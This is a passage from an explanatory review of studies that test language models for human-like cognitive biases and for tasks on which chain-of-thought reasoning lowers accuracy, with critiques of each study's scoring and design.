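In one test, a story says that Michelle was very hungry and found nothing in the refrigerator. The model must choose whether she is more likely to buy food or to buy food for a particular reason. The second option can never be more likely than the first. The reason fits the story in the original version and is irrelevant in the altered one. Of 400 such pairs, GPT-4o failed only the original version in 360 and only the altered version in 5 (z ≈ 18.6). Asking it to think step by step reduced the 360 to 281. With three solved examples in the prompt, such mismatches almost vanished.

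Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not truly reason, but a human-like conjunction fallacy would produce the same pattern. People choose the feminist bank teller because the added detail fits Linda's description, and they would be much less likely to choose an option that added a random hobby. The stories were newly generated, so recall of published answers is unlikely to explain the errors.

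Another test looks more like evidence of recall. Each prompt contained one solved example, either the original Linda problem or a similar one about a man called Bob. Of 500 new problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 only when the example was Linda and 13 only when it was Bob. For Mistral Large, the counts were 286 and 18. GPT-4o showed no such difference when it answered directly, but did with chain of thought.

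The Bob example also has a different life story, though, and lists the correct option second instead of first. Most of the templates for the test problems put the correct option first, as the Linda example does. A model that copied the position of the right answer from the example would therefore do better with Linda even if the name had no effect.

Other changes gave mixed results. Most models did worse on syllogisms when synonyms replaced "all" and "some", but Llama 3 70B did not. Replacing a celebrity with an unknown person helped GPT-4 Turbo, but for GPT-3.5 the difference was significant in only one of six prompting conditions. The clearest sign of familiarity came from a mathematical puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses, which GPT-4 and Claude solved less often when the horses were changed to other animals.

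### Newer models and new traps

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3, an openly published model, on 200 reworded variants of each cognitive reflection problem at many points during its initial training. The paper compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct and tempting answers, so the model had no chance to write out any reasoning. The version with 7 billion parameters mostly favored the tempting answer on the bat-and-ball problem and on one about lily pads that double in area every day. The version with 32 billion parameters switched back and forth between the tempting and correct answers, even late in training.

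The 32-billion-parameter model could therefore solve reworded problems before any post-training, but not reliably. If a study tests only one release of a model, its result may not hold for earlier or later releases.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 100 questions with traps aimed at language models rather than people. In one question, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model must decide whether to walk or sail there. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to get there too. The models averaged 40% on questions of this kind but 95% on questions about growth, which include problems like the lily pads. Tang suggests that the models have seen many classic examples of growth problems.

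One would expect that pattern if models learn to avoid particular famous traps. But Tang did not pair each question with a familiar original, so the comparison cannot separate familiarity from difficulty. Each category has only five questions. Tang designed them to be trivial for people but ran no formal human comparison. The paper's figures for the number of runs are also inconsistent.

### Money illusion

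Money illusion is the tendency to judge sums of money by their face value and neglect inflation. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) tested for it with twelve scenarios from a 1997 study by Shafir, Diamond and Tversky. They gave each scenario ten times to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In one scenario, Ann gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation, and Barbara gets 5% in a year with 4% inflation. After inflation, Ann's pay has grown by about twice as much. When asked who was doing better economically, 98% of the models' answers named Ann, compared with 71% of people's in the original study. Another question described three house sales, only one of which made a gain after inflation. The models picked that sale in 98% of their answers, and people did so in 37% of theirs. People more often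 chose the sale with the largest gain in dollars.

Other answers were closer to people's. In a scenario where all prices and incomes had risen by 25%, the models answered a third of the time that they would now be less likely to buy an armchair whose price had risen from $400 to $500. 38% of people gave the same answer. When asked whether Ann or Barbara was happier, the models chose Barbara 53% of the time, compared with 64% for people.

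The happiness question is a poor test of bias in a model because it is about how someone else feels. If people are prone to money illusion, Barbara may well be happier, so that answer is a reasonable prediction. The armchair question is closer to a test of the original bias because it is about the model's own choice, although models don't actually make such purchases.

Ciganovic and colleagues kept the original wording, and in some answers the models identified the scenario as money illusion or even cited the 1997 study. Some high scores may therefore come from recall. New sums and stories would have helped show to what extent the models reason about inflation when the question does not resemble a published test.

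### Judging someone else's inference

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tests a different failure, in which people condemn others for an inference they make themselves. It reports five experiments with more than 5,000 trials on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compares the results with Cao and colleagues' 2019 study of people.

In the first experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the probability that the man is the doctor. It then learns that one of the two has performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates how many doctors and how many nurses perform surgery. If p is the first estimate for the person who operated, and d and n are the shares of doctors and nurses who operate, Bayes' rule gives

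P(doctor | operated) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·n)

Both models initially rated the man as more likely to be the doctor, with median estimates of 67% for Claude and 73% for GPT-4o. Both then revised their estimates in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. But they almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery. With n = 0, the formula gives 100% whatever the value of p, and the models' answers were sometimes lower. Claude always answered 100% if it had estimated the shares beforehand, but its median answer was 95% if it estimated them afterwards.

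The main experiment put the two tasks in one conversation. The models first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they read about Person X, who learned that a man and a woman had each performed surgery and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1. Claude gave the lowest score for fairness and justness every time.

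Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy and say it is stronger than in humans. But the models' own estimates could justify the low accuracy ratings. Suppose that the man has a 70% chance of being the doctor and the woman 30%, and that half of doctors and a tenth of nurses operate. A man who operated is then a doctor with probability 92%, and a woman who operated with probability 68%, so Person X is right. If no nurses operate, both probabilities are 100% and Person X is wrong. In the first experiment, the models had estimated that 0% of nurses operate, so calling the statement inaccurate was consistent with their own estimates. This does not explain why they also rated the statement so low for fairness.

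It also fits less well with a pilot study about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, in which Person X judged by activities such as carving a pig or pouring concrete. People outside these trades also do these things, so the share of men in each trade should still matter. People condemned Person X less for these judgments than for the one about doctors, and their condemnation was not significant for construction workers. Both models gave clearly negative ratings for all three trades. However, the models were not asked for their own probabilities in the pilot study, so it shows that they were harsher than people but not that they contradicted themselves.

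## Large batteries of bias tests

Several research groups have built batteries, large collections of bias tests that a program can give to many models and score. They built them because a dozen classic puzzles cannot show how common a bias is across models, or whether it depends on the wording of one famous problem.

### Templates and scenarios

Malberg and colleagues started from a chart of 188 cognitive biases and selected 30 that management researchers often discuss. For each bias they wrote a control template and a treatment template, each a vignette with gaps to fill in. The anchoring templates, for example, have gaps for the type of manager, the organisation and the resource to be allocated.

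Malberg and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill the gaps in the templates. To vary the content, they first had it write 200 scenarios, covering eight management jobs in each of 25 industries. In one scenario, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company sets a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The program copied the same details into both versions and added an anchor of 87% to the treatment version. They filled each of the 30 pairs of templates five times per scenario, which gave 30,000 paired tests. They checked 300 of these by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

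The models answered on a seven-point scale or chose one of 11 percentages from 0% to 100%. They could reason freely before answering, and a second call to the same model then extracted the chosen option. Half of the tests listed the options in reverse order, to offset any preference for the first option.

Some pairs swap a label instead of adding something irrelevant. In the test for status-quo bias, the preference for keeping things as they are, the control version describes one of two options as the current arrangement, and the treatment version describes the other as current. A model with the bias will switch its choice to match the label, while a model that simply favors the first option will choose it both times.

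### The signed bias score

A score has to make results comparable across scales of different lengths. Kraishan uses

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answer options, and k is +1 if the treatment version raises people's answers and −1 if it lowers them. The largest possible shift is n − 1 options, so s runs from −1 to +1. The score is positive when the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's.

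Take the library vignette, where option 1 is 0% of the budget and option 11 is 100%. Suppose a model's answers average 5.0 in the control version and 6.6 in the treatment version. People's answers would rise too, so k is +1 and

s = (6.6 − 5.0) / (11 − 1) = 0.16

Each option is worth 10% of the budget, so mentioning 80% raised the model's choice by 16 percentage points.

Now suppose a second model's average falls from 5.0 to 3.4, giving a score of −0.16. An unsigned score, which drops the minus sign, would be 0.16 for both models, although the first model's average moved towards the number and the second's moved away from it. Signed scores can also mislead, since an item at +0.4 and another at −0.4 average to zero. It is therefore best to report both signed and unsigned scores.

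Random variation also counts as bias in unsigned scores. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picked answers at random. Its average signed score was about zero, as expected, but its average unsigned score was 0.54, higher than any of the 20 language models' averages, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.41.

The size of a bias score also depends on the denominator. Malberg and colleagues usually divide the difference between two answers by the larger answer. On a seven-point scale, a move from 1 to 2 scores 0.50 and a move from 6 to 7 scores 0.14. Dividing by n − 1, here 6, gives 0.17 for both moves, so the sizes of scores from the two methods can't be compared.

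### A thousand answers to five questions

Repeated runs of one item still count as one item, so a battery needs many items. Suppose researchers can afford 1,000 runs to measure anchoring. Assume that the true score varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that single runs of an item vary around its true score with a standard deviation of 0.3. With m items and r runs of each, the standard error of the average score, which is its typical distance from the average over all possible items, is

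√(0.2²/m + 0.3²/(m × r))

Five items with 200 runs each give a standard error of 0.09. Fifty items with 20 runs each give 0.03 with the same total number of runs. More runs of the original five items could never bring the standard error much below 0.09, because the error from differences between items shrinks only when items are added. If the researchers treated their 1,000 runs of five items as 1,000 independent observations, they would calculate a standard error of about 0.01 and be far too confident in their result.

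In Kraishan's results for loss aversion, the average score was −0.59 and all seven models scored in the same direction, but the five items differed so much that the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to +0.03.

Generated scenarios only partly solve the problem. The 1,000 anchoring tests by Malberg and colleagues vary the industry, the job and the anchor, but they all come from one pair of templates, so a weakness in those templates would affect every test.

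### Two broad surveys

Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of their 20 models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most average scores were in the direction of the human bias, including 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Scores varied widely between models. On anchoring, they ranged from −0.05 for a small WizardLM model to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku.

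The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, the habit of seeking information that could not change a decision. The control question was about how confident the model was in a plan, and the treatment question was about whether it needed more information. This makes the result one of the harder ones to interpret, because a sensible manager could be fairly confident in a plan and still want to know more.

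On average, the models showed two biases strongly in reverse. They more often preferred change, the opposite of status-quo bias. They also more often sold the investment that had fallen, the opposite of the disposition effect, which is people's tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen.

A low bias score did not always mean good judgment. The smallest Llama model had a surprisingly low average, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests.

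In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates by hand, covering eight biases. A program filled each template in 25 ways, and each filled version appeared at five levels of detail, making 27,500 prompts. From these, 45 models produced nearly 2.9 million responses, though the responses for any one bias came from only 20 to 40 templates.

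The score is the share of a model's responses that match the biased answer. Averaged over the eight biases, it ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, but the Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters did no better than the one with 32 billion, which gave biased answers 31% of the time.

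More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. For availability, the share of biased answers fell from 28% at the lowest level of detail to 13% at the fourth of five levels. But extra detail increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character instead of their situation. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the added context drew attention to the misleading parts of the scenario.

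These percentages do not come from comparing a treatment version with a control version. A model that picked at random from three options, one of them biased, would give the biased answer a third of the time. Some of the 57.3% may therefore reflect a very small model's inability to answer the questions.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used far fewer questions but separated two kinds that other batteries mix. Six questions were about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble, and ten were about beliefs, such as how probable something is. The researchers put each question 100 times to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024: a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They classed every response as rational, human-like (the usual human error) or other.

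One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first part and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B always took the sure option. All four large models also showed ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds, in every run.

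The belief questions included tests for the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely next time). All four large models answered both correctly in every run. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions but mostly human-like on five of the six preference questions. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, was mostly rational on only two of the belief questions.

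The same pattern appeared across the four families. The table shows how the share of each kind of response changed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger models against smaller ones | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

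Neuroscience News describes a similar split in a separate study led by Yang Chen of Western University. GPT-4 was more accurate than its predecessor on analytical problems, but it sometimes showed stronger biases in tasks that called for judgment.

The evidence for the change on preference questions is limited because there were only six of them. Repeating them 100 times added little, since the four large models usually gave the same kind of response in every run. Bini and colleagues allow for this by treating responses to the same question as related. Counting GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 also weakens the comparison by size, because GPT-4o is newer and scores higher on a general knowledge test. Contamination may also have helped the newer models with the belief questions, since most of the questions came from well-known papers.

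A forecasting task gives some independent support for the results on beliefs. Models saw a chart of 40 values generated by

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, ρ measures how strongly each value depends on the one before, and εₜ is random noise. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, expecting high values to stay high for too long. The smaller models made the same mistake when forecasting the next value, while the larger ones were about right. But the larger models also made it when they forecast five steps ahead, so their advantage on belief questions has limits.

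Bini and colleagues think that training on human feedback may make models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power help models find correct statistical answers. They did not test either explanation.

### Prompts meant to correct the biases

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases with prompts. They told the models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility theory, the standard of rational choice in economics, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. This raised the share of rational responses by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Telling the models to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered that share by about 4 points on preference questions.

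Adding more guidance to the rational-investor prompt did not help. On three questions about gains, losses and probabilities, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which brought no reliable improvement. In another version, they added a summary of typical human errors and told the models to avoid them. Rational responses fell by 29 points compared with the rational-investor prompt alone, and human-like ones rose by about 20. This fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's finding that models imitate the behaviour described in a psychology abstract.

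In another study of financial decisions, Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans tested the largest set of models, 48 in all, for 11 biases. LeCompte summarises their January 2026 paper, *Artificially Biased Intelligence*, in *AIs Only Human?*. Auburn University (2026), where Sirmans teaches, reports that the models showed many of the same biases as human investors. If preferences and beliefs change in opposite directions as models improve, as Bini and colleagues found, a total could hide both trends, so each bias needs a separate result.

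### Why the results disagree

Framing shows how far apart batteries can be.

| Study | Framing test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malberg and colleagues | Rate something described by a positive percentage or by the matching negative one | Average score of +0.41 |
| Kraishan | Five items from the same battery | Average score of −0.34 |
| Knipper and colleagues | Choose between options described in different ways, such as a surgeon with an 11% death rate and one with an 83% success rate | 6% to 87% biased answers, depending on the model |
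| Bini and colleagues | Choose between a sure amount and a gamble, described as gains and then as losses | Three large models always human-like, one always rational |

These are three different tests. In the surgeon example, the first surgeon is better, since an 11% death rate means an 89% success rate. A model can get this right by subtracting. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, the two descriptions are equivalent, and the only error is to rate them differently.

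The procedures also differ. Malberg and colleagues presented the two versions in separate calls and let models reason before choosing. Bini and colleagues put both parts of the gamble question in one prompt and told the model to treat them separately, but it could still compare them. They also asked for the choice before the explanation, so the models could not work through the problem in writing first.

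Kraishan's result is harder to explain because the items came from Malberg and colleagues' own battery. Kraishan points to averaging ten answers per version instead of scoring single ones, using only five items per bias, and testing newer models. The formulas also differ, which could explain the result. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer before multiplying by k, and Kraishan reverses the subtraction. Kraishan describes using the battery's own values of k. If those values were not adjusted for the reversed order, a human-like framing effect would come out negative.

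The same mistake could explain why most of Kraishan's other scores are negative. Anchoring could be an exception if Malberg and colleagues scored it by how close each answer came to the anchor, which their general formula allows. Rescoring Kraishan's published data would show whether the mistake explains the negative scores. Until then, the reversed framing effect is weak evidence that newer models differ from people.

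The method used to judge which answers are biased can also affect the results. *MindScope* (2024), one such battery, reports that GPT-4 judged the answers of 12 models and itself showed the fewest biases. Earlier experiments had supported using GPT-4 as a judge, but a judge may miss errors that it also makes.

Some questions have no clear norm, or the scoring uses the wrong one. In one example, one person is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other a shirt and dress trousers. Knipper and colleagues count it as bias to say that the person in the shirt is the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so by Bayes' rule the clothes are evidence, though it would be an error to treat them as proof. Across the 45 models, this type of question produced some of the highest rates of supposedly biased answers.

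The loss-aversion test by Malberg and colleagues has a similar problem. It offers a sure gain of a, or a gamble that wins λa or loses a with equal probability, where λ is greater than 2. They describe the gamble as better on average, but its average value is

(λa − a) / 2 = a(λ − 1) / 2

The gamble's average value is greater than the sure amount a only if λ is greater than 3. If a is $100 and λ is 2.5, the gamble wins $250 or loses $100 with equal probability. Its average value is $75, so a model that takes the sure $100 is not making a mistake. Even when the gamble is worth more on average, expected utility theory allows a cautious person to refuse it.

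The choice of questions may also explain why the batteries give different results on model size. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between size and bias, while Knipper and colleagues found less bias in larger models. Bini and colleagues found that larger models were less biased on questions about beliefs but more biased on questions about preferences. A battery consisting mostly of probability problems would therefore tend to make larger models look less biased, while one consisting mostly of gambles could make them look more biased.

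## Tasks on which thinking aloud makes people worse

Most tests of cognitive bias look for errors that careful thought should correct, but on some other tasks people do worse if they put their thoughts into words. Liu and colleagues sorted the psychological studies in which thinking had worsened people's performance into six kinds. They adapted one study of each kind for language models and tested whether chain of thought also lowered the models' accuracy.

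Each experiment compared two prompts. One was an instruction to give only the answer, with a limit of 10 tokens. The other was an instruction to reason first, often worded "Let's think step by step", and usually allowed 1,000 tokens. Reasoning first made nearly every model worse on three of the tasks, and the results on the other three were mixed. The models all date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

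### Artificial grammars

An artificial grammar is a set of rules that generates strings of letters. Psychologists study implicit statistical learning by having people memorise some valid strings and then testing whether they can recognise new valid ones.

*Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks* (Fallshore and Schooler, 1993) used a grammar that works like a small map. A string follows a path from the start to the exit, and each letter leads to the next point.

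| Point | Letters that can come next |
|---|---|
| Start | T (go to 1) or P (go to 3) |
| 1 | S (stay at 1) or X (go to 2) |
| 2 | X (go to 3) or S (exit) |
| 3 | T (stay at 3) or V (go to 4) |
| 4 | P (go to 2) or V (exit) |

The string TXXVPS is valid because T leads to point 1, X to 2, X to 3, V to 4, P back to 2, and S to the exit. TPXS is invalid because T leads to point 1, where the next letter can't be P. PTXVV is invalid because P and T lead to point 3, where the next letter can't be X.

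Someone who had studied the valid strings might correctly say that they all start with P or T and end with S or VV. But the invalid strings TPXS and PTXVV also fit that description, so it doesn't rule them out. A feeling for which letters go together can catch TPXS, because P never comes straight after T in the 15 strings that Fallshore and Schooler had students memorise. It may still miss PTXVV, because every pair of neighbouring letters in PTXVV occurs in those strings.

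After memorising the strings, half the students spent four minutes describing the rules they had picked up, while the other half described the rules of a sport. Everyone then sorted 88 cards into valid and invalid strings. The students who had described the rules of the grammar sorted an average of 47.7 cards correctly, and the others averaged 56.1. Guessing would give an average of 44. The analysis included only 21 students.

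Liu and colleagues generated 100 new grammars of similar structure. For each one, they put 15 valid strings in the prompt and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. They tested 44 new strings per grammar, half of them valid and half with one letter changed, for a total of 4,400 problems.

The students worked from memory and described the rules once, before the test. The models had access to the 15 strings throughout, and with chain of thought they reasoned separately about each new string. Liu and colleagues also told the models from the start that the strings followed rules, whereas the students learned this only after memorising the strings.

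| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

Seven of these eight models did worse with chain of thought. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose small improvement was not significant. Three of the Llama models lost only about two points, but they were already close to the 50% guessing rate without it.

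One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows how written reasoning could go wrong. The model wrote that all 15 example strings had seven letters and rejected a valid new string, DGBDQC, because it had six. The examples actually had between five and seven letters. Every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC occurs somewhere in the examples, so checking the pairs would have led to the right answer.

Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for such pairs on a subset of 440 problems. It got 68.4% right, compared with 62.5% for ordinary chain of thought and 94.0% for direct answering. When GPT-4o instead produced five lines of reasoning and voted for the best, it got 64.6% right. Chain of thought also lowered its accuracy on grammars with four or five points instead of six. With three points, GPT-4o solved every problem with or without chain of thought.

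The largest loss in the study, also reported in its abstract, is 36.3 percentage points, the difference between 57.7% for o1-preview and 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared it with GPT-4o instead. The figure therefore combines the effect of reasoning with the effects of every other difference between the two models.

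GPT-4o's own results suggest that reasoning accounts for most of the gap. Its accuracy fell by 31.5 points with chain of thought on what appear to be the same 440 problems. But those problems came from only 10 grammars, and on the full set of 100 it fell by 23.1 points. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the effect of chain of thought on GPT-4o, because it compares the model with itself across more grammars.

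### Recognising faces

For the second task, Liu and colleagues adapted the bank-robbery experiment on verbal overshadowing. In the original, participants watched a video of the robbery and spent 20 minutes on something unrelated. Some then described the robber's face for five minutes. Of those who described it, 38% picked the robber from eight similar faces, compared with 64% of those who didn't. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), later replications found a much smaller loss of 4 percentage points when people described the face straight after the video.

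Liu and colleagues gave the models a picture of a face and then five more pictures, one of which showed the same person. They made 500 of these problems with an image generator. The people in each problem all had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so a description of only these features would fit all five candidates.

The first picture stayed in the prompt, so this tested matching rather than memory. Liu and colleagues had tried adding unrelated tasks after the first picture, as in the human experiment. Some of these made the answers erratic, and others had little effect because the model still had access to the picture.

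| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

All six models did worse with chain of thought, though the larger InternVL2 model's drop was not significant. Both InternVL2 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing because they often answered that all the pictures showed the same person, so their drops are weak evidence about face recognition. The best evidence comes from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which each dropped between 11 and 15 percentage points.

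Liu and colleagues explain the human result by noting that people tend to describe separate features, while recognising a face depends more on how the features are arranged. One of their follow-up tests casts some doubt on whether models fail for the same reason. They gave GPT-4o 100 problems in which the five candidates had different descriptions. Words should be more useful here, because hair colour or age could rule out some candidates. Yet chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32%, more than twice the loss in the original version.

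Liu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o had just mixed up the pictures. They gave it two at a time and asked whether both showed the same person. Its accuracy still fell, from 72% to 62%, although with only 100 problems, part of the drop could be chance.

### Labels with exceptions

The third task was learning labels when a tempting rule has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had people learn to sort ten vehicles into two invented categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, a feature that suggested a cold or a warm climate, and three irrelevant features. Participants guessed a vehicle's category, learned the answer and studied it for seven seconds. They repeated the list until they got all ten right in one round or had completed 15 rounds.

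In one version, the climate feature predicted the category of only eight of the ten vehicles, so participants could get all ten right only by using the colours. Of the participants who explained aloud why each vehicle might belong to its category, 52% never had a perfect round, compared with 25% of the others.

But the other participants were also thinking aloud, since their instructions were to say whatever came to mind. The experiment therefore shows that explaining was worse than another way of thinking aloud, but not that either was worse than silence. Williams and colleagues chose this comparison to separate the effect of explaining from the effect of talking. In a second experiment, participants learned which people gave to charity. Those who explained each case made more errors than those who only expected to explain it later.

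Liu and colleagues gave models 240 lists of ten vehicles and replaced the colour with a licence plate. They made several other changes:

- The models reasoned before each guess, whereas people had explained after learning the answer.
- All the earlier descriptions, guesses and answers stayed in the prompt, so the models could look up every licence plate they had seen.
- The comparison was with direct answering instead of a freer form of thinking aloud.
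- The exceptions seem to have stayed the same from round to round. In the human experiment, they changed.

The models needed far more rounds with chain of thought than without it. GPT-4o averaged 12.5 rounds with it and 2.9 without, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.4 and 2.3, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 5.5 and 2.4.

A simple example shows why a model that follows the climate rule never finishes. Suppose that the rule is "cold-climate vehicles are in Class A and warm-climate vehicles are in Class B", and that it holds for eight vehicles out of ten. A model that applies the rule to every vehicle scores

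(8 × 1) + (2 × 0) = 8

in every round. It gets the same two vehicles wrong each time, and hearing the right answers makes no difference unless it stops applying the rule to them. A model that relies on licence plates has to guess in the first round and will get about five right. From then on, it can copy the answers it has already received and score ten.

GPT-4o's results were similar. In the first round, it did better with chain of thought than with direct answering. When it answered directly, it reached a perfect score in the second or third round, but with chain of thought it levelled off at an average of about eight out of ten and was still there after 15 rounds. Following the rule would produce an average of eight, but counting which vehicles GPT-4o got wrong would be a stronger test of whether it did so. Williams and colleagues made such a count in their charity experiment and found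 that people who explained made significantly more errors than the others on the exceptions, but not on the cases that fitted the pattern.

GPT-4o could solve the task with chain of thought if the prompt included a method. When Liu and colleagues told it to check whether an earlier vehicle had the same licence plate, it learned 14 of 15 lists. When they also told it to ignore the other features, it learned every list by the second round.

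Another variation is harder to reconcile with the human result. Liu and colleagues replaced the licence plate with a 0 for every Class A vehicle and a 1 for every Class B vehicle. Explaining makes people look for broad patterns, and this one had no exceptions. When the climate feature had no exceptions in the human experiment, people who explained learned slightly, but not significantly, faster than the others. But GPT-4o with chain of thought failed to learn 29 of 30 lists within seven rounds. When it answered directly, it needed fewer than two rounds on average. So GPT-4o may have had trouble for a different reason than people do, perhaps because a climate seems more meaningful than a digit.

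### Spotting a contradiction

*Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports five studies in which people were worse at noticing a contradiction after they had tried to explain it away. For example, the statements "If the bell rings, then it is always the case that the dog barks" and "The bell rang, but the dog did not bark" contradict each other. Someone who has to explain them might suggest that the dog was asleep. They are then reading "always" as "usually", so the two statements no longer seem to conflict.

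The human experiment used 12 pairs of claims like the bell and the dog. Liu and colleagues used 1,608, mostly from MNLI and SNLI, two published collections of sentence pairs. They turned each pair into two problems. One contained a contradiction of the form "if A, then always B" and "A, but not B". The other contained "if A, then always B" and "not B", which are consistent with each other because A may also be false.

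The researchers tested the model with two chain-of-thought prompts and averaged the results, which were very similar. With one prompt, the model had to reason before answering. With the other, it had to explain why the second statement could be true. The human participants had a slightly different task, which was to explain how both statements could be true together.

The table shows accuracy with direct answering and then with chain of thought.

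| Source of the pairs | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 53.2% → 93.9% | 55.6% → 81.6% | 62.7% → 58.8% | 65.2% → 67.5% | 73.2% → 68.2% |
| SNLI | 51.4% → 94.3% | 50.4% → 82.3% | 66.2% → 58.7% | 67.4% → 69.8% | 68.8% → 63.9% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 51.0% → 74.0% | 50.0% → 65.8% | 54.5% → 51.8% | 56.7% → 57.8% | 60.5% → 61.5% |

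Liu and colleagues attribute the improvements to the large amount of logic in the models' training data, which written reasoning allowed the models to use. The people Khemlani and Johnson-Laird recruited had no training in logic.

Another, simpler explanation for the large improvements is that GPT-4o and Llama scored close to the guessing rate of 50% when they answered directly, so they had almost no accuracy to lose. For instance, a model could get 50% by treating every "not B" as a contradiction, and any reasoning about A would then help. The people in the original studies could detect similar contradictions when they had not explained them first, so a fair test of whether explaining does harm requires models that can do the same.

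Among the three models that did somewhat better than chance, chain of thought made Claude 3 Opus less accurate on all three sets of problems and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate on two. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may resemble the human effect. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than Opus when answering directly, and chain of thought made Sonnet slightly more accurate.

### Tilting glasses

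The fifth task came from a 1999 experiment by Schwartz and Black. People saw a drawing of two glasses of different sizes, one containing water. They had to mark how much water the empty glass would need so that, when both glasses were tilted, the water would reach the rim at the same angle. They did better when they imagined tilting the glasses than when they reasoned in words.

Geometry can also give the answer. Take a rectangular glass of width w and height H that is at least half full, with water to a depth of h. Tilting it by an angle θ raises the water on the lower side by (w/2) × tan θ. The water reaches the rim when this equals the empty space above it:

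(w/2) × tan θ = H − h

If the first glass is 2 units wide and 4 high, with water 3 units deep, then tan θ is 1 and the angle is 45°. If the second glass is 3 units wide and also 4 high, the water rises by 1.5 units at 45°, so it should be 2.5 units deep to reach the rim.

The models of the time could not draw a water line, so Liu and colleagues marked four levels on the empty glass and had the models choose one, which made chance accuracy 25%. Chain of thought made no significant difference to any model's accuracy. GPT-4o went from 38% without it to 40% with it, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 35% to 36%, both Claude models from 42% to 38%, and an InternVL2 model from 39% to 31%.

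With only 100 problems, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 40% is about 7 points, if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. A loss would have to be about 14 points to be clearly distinguishable from noise, so the experiment could easily have missed one as large as GPT-4o's loss on the faces.

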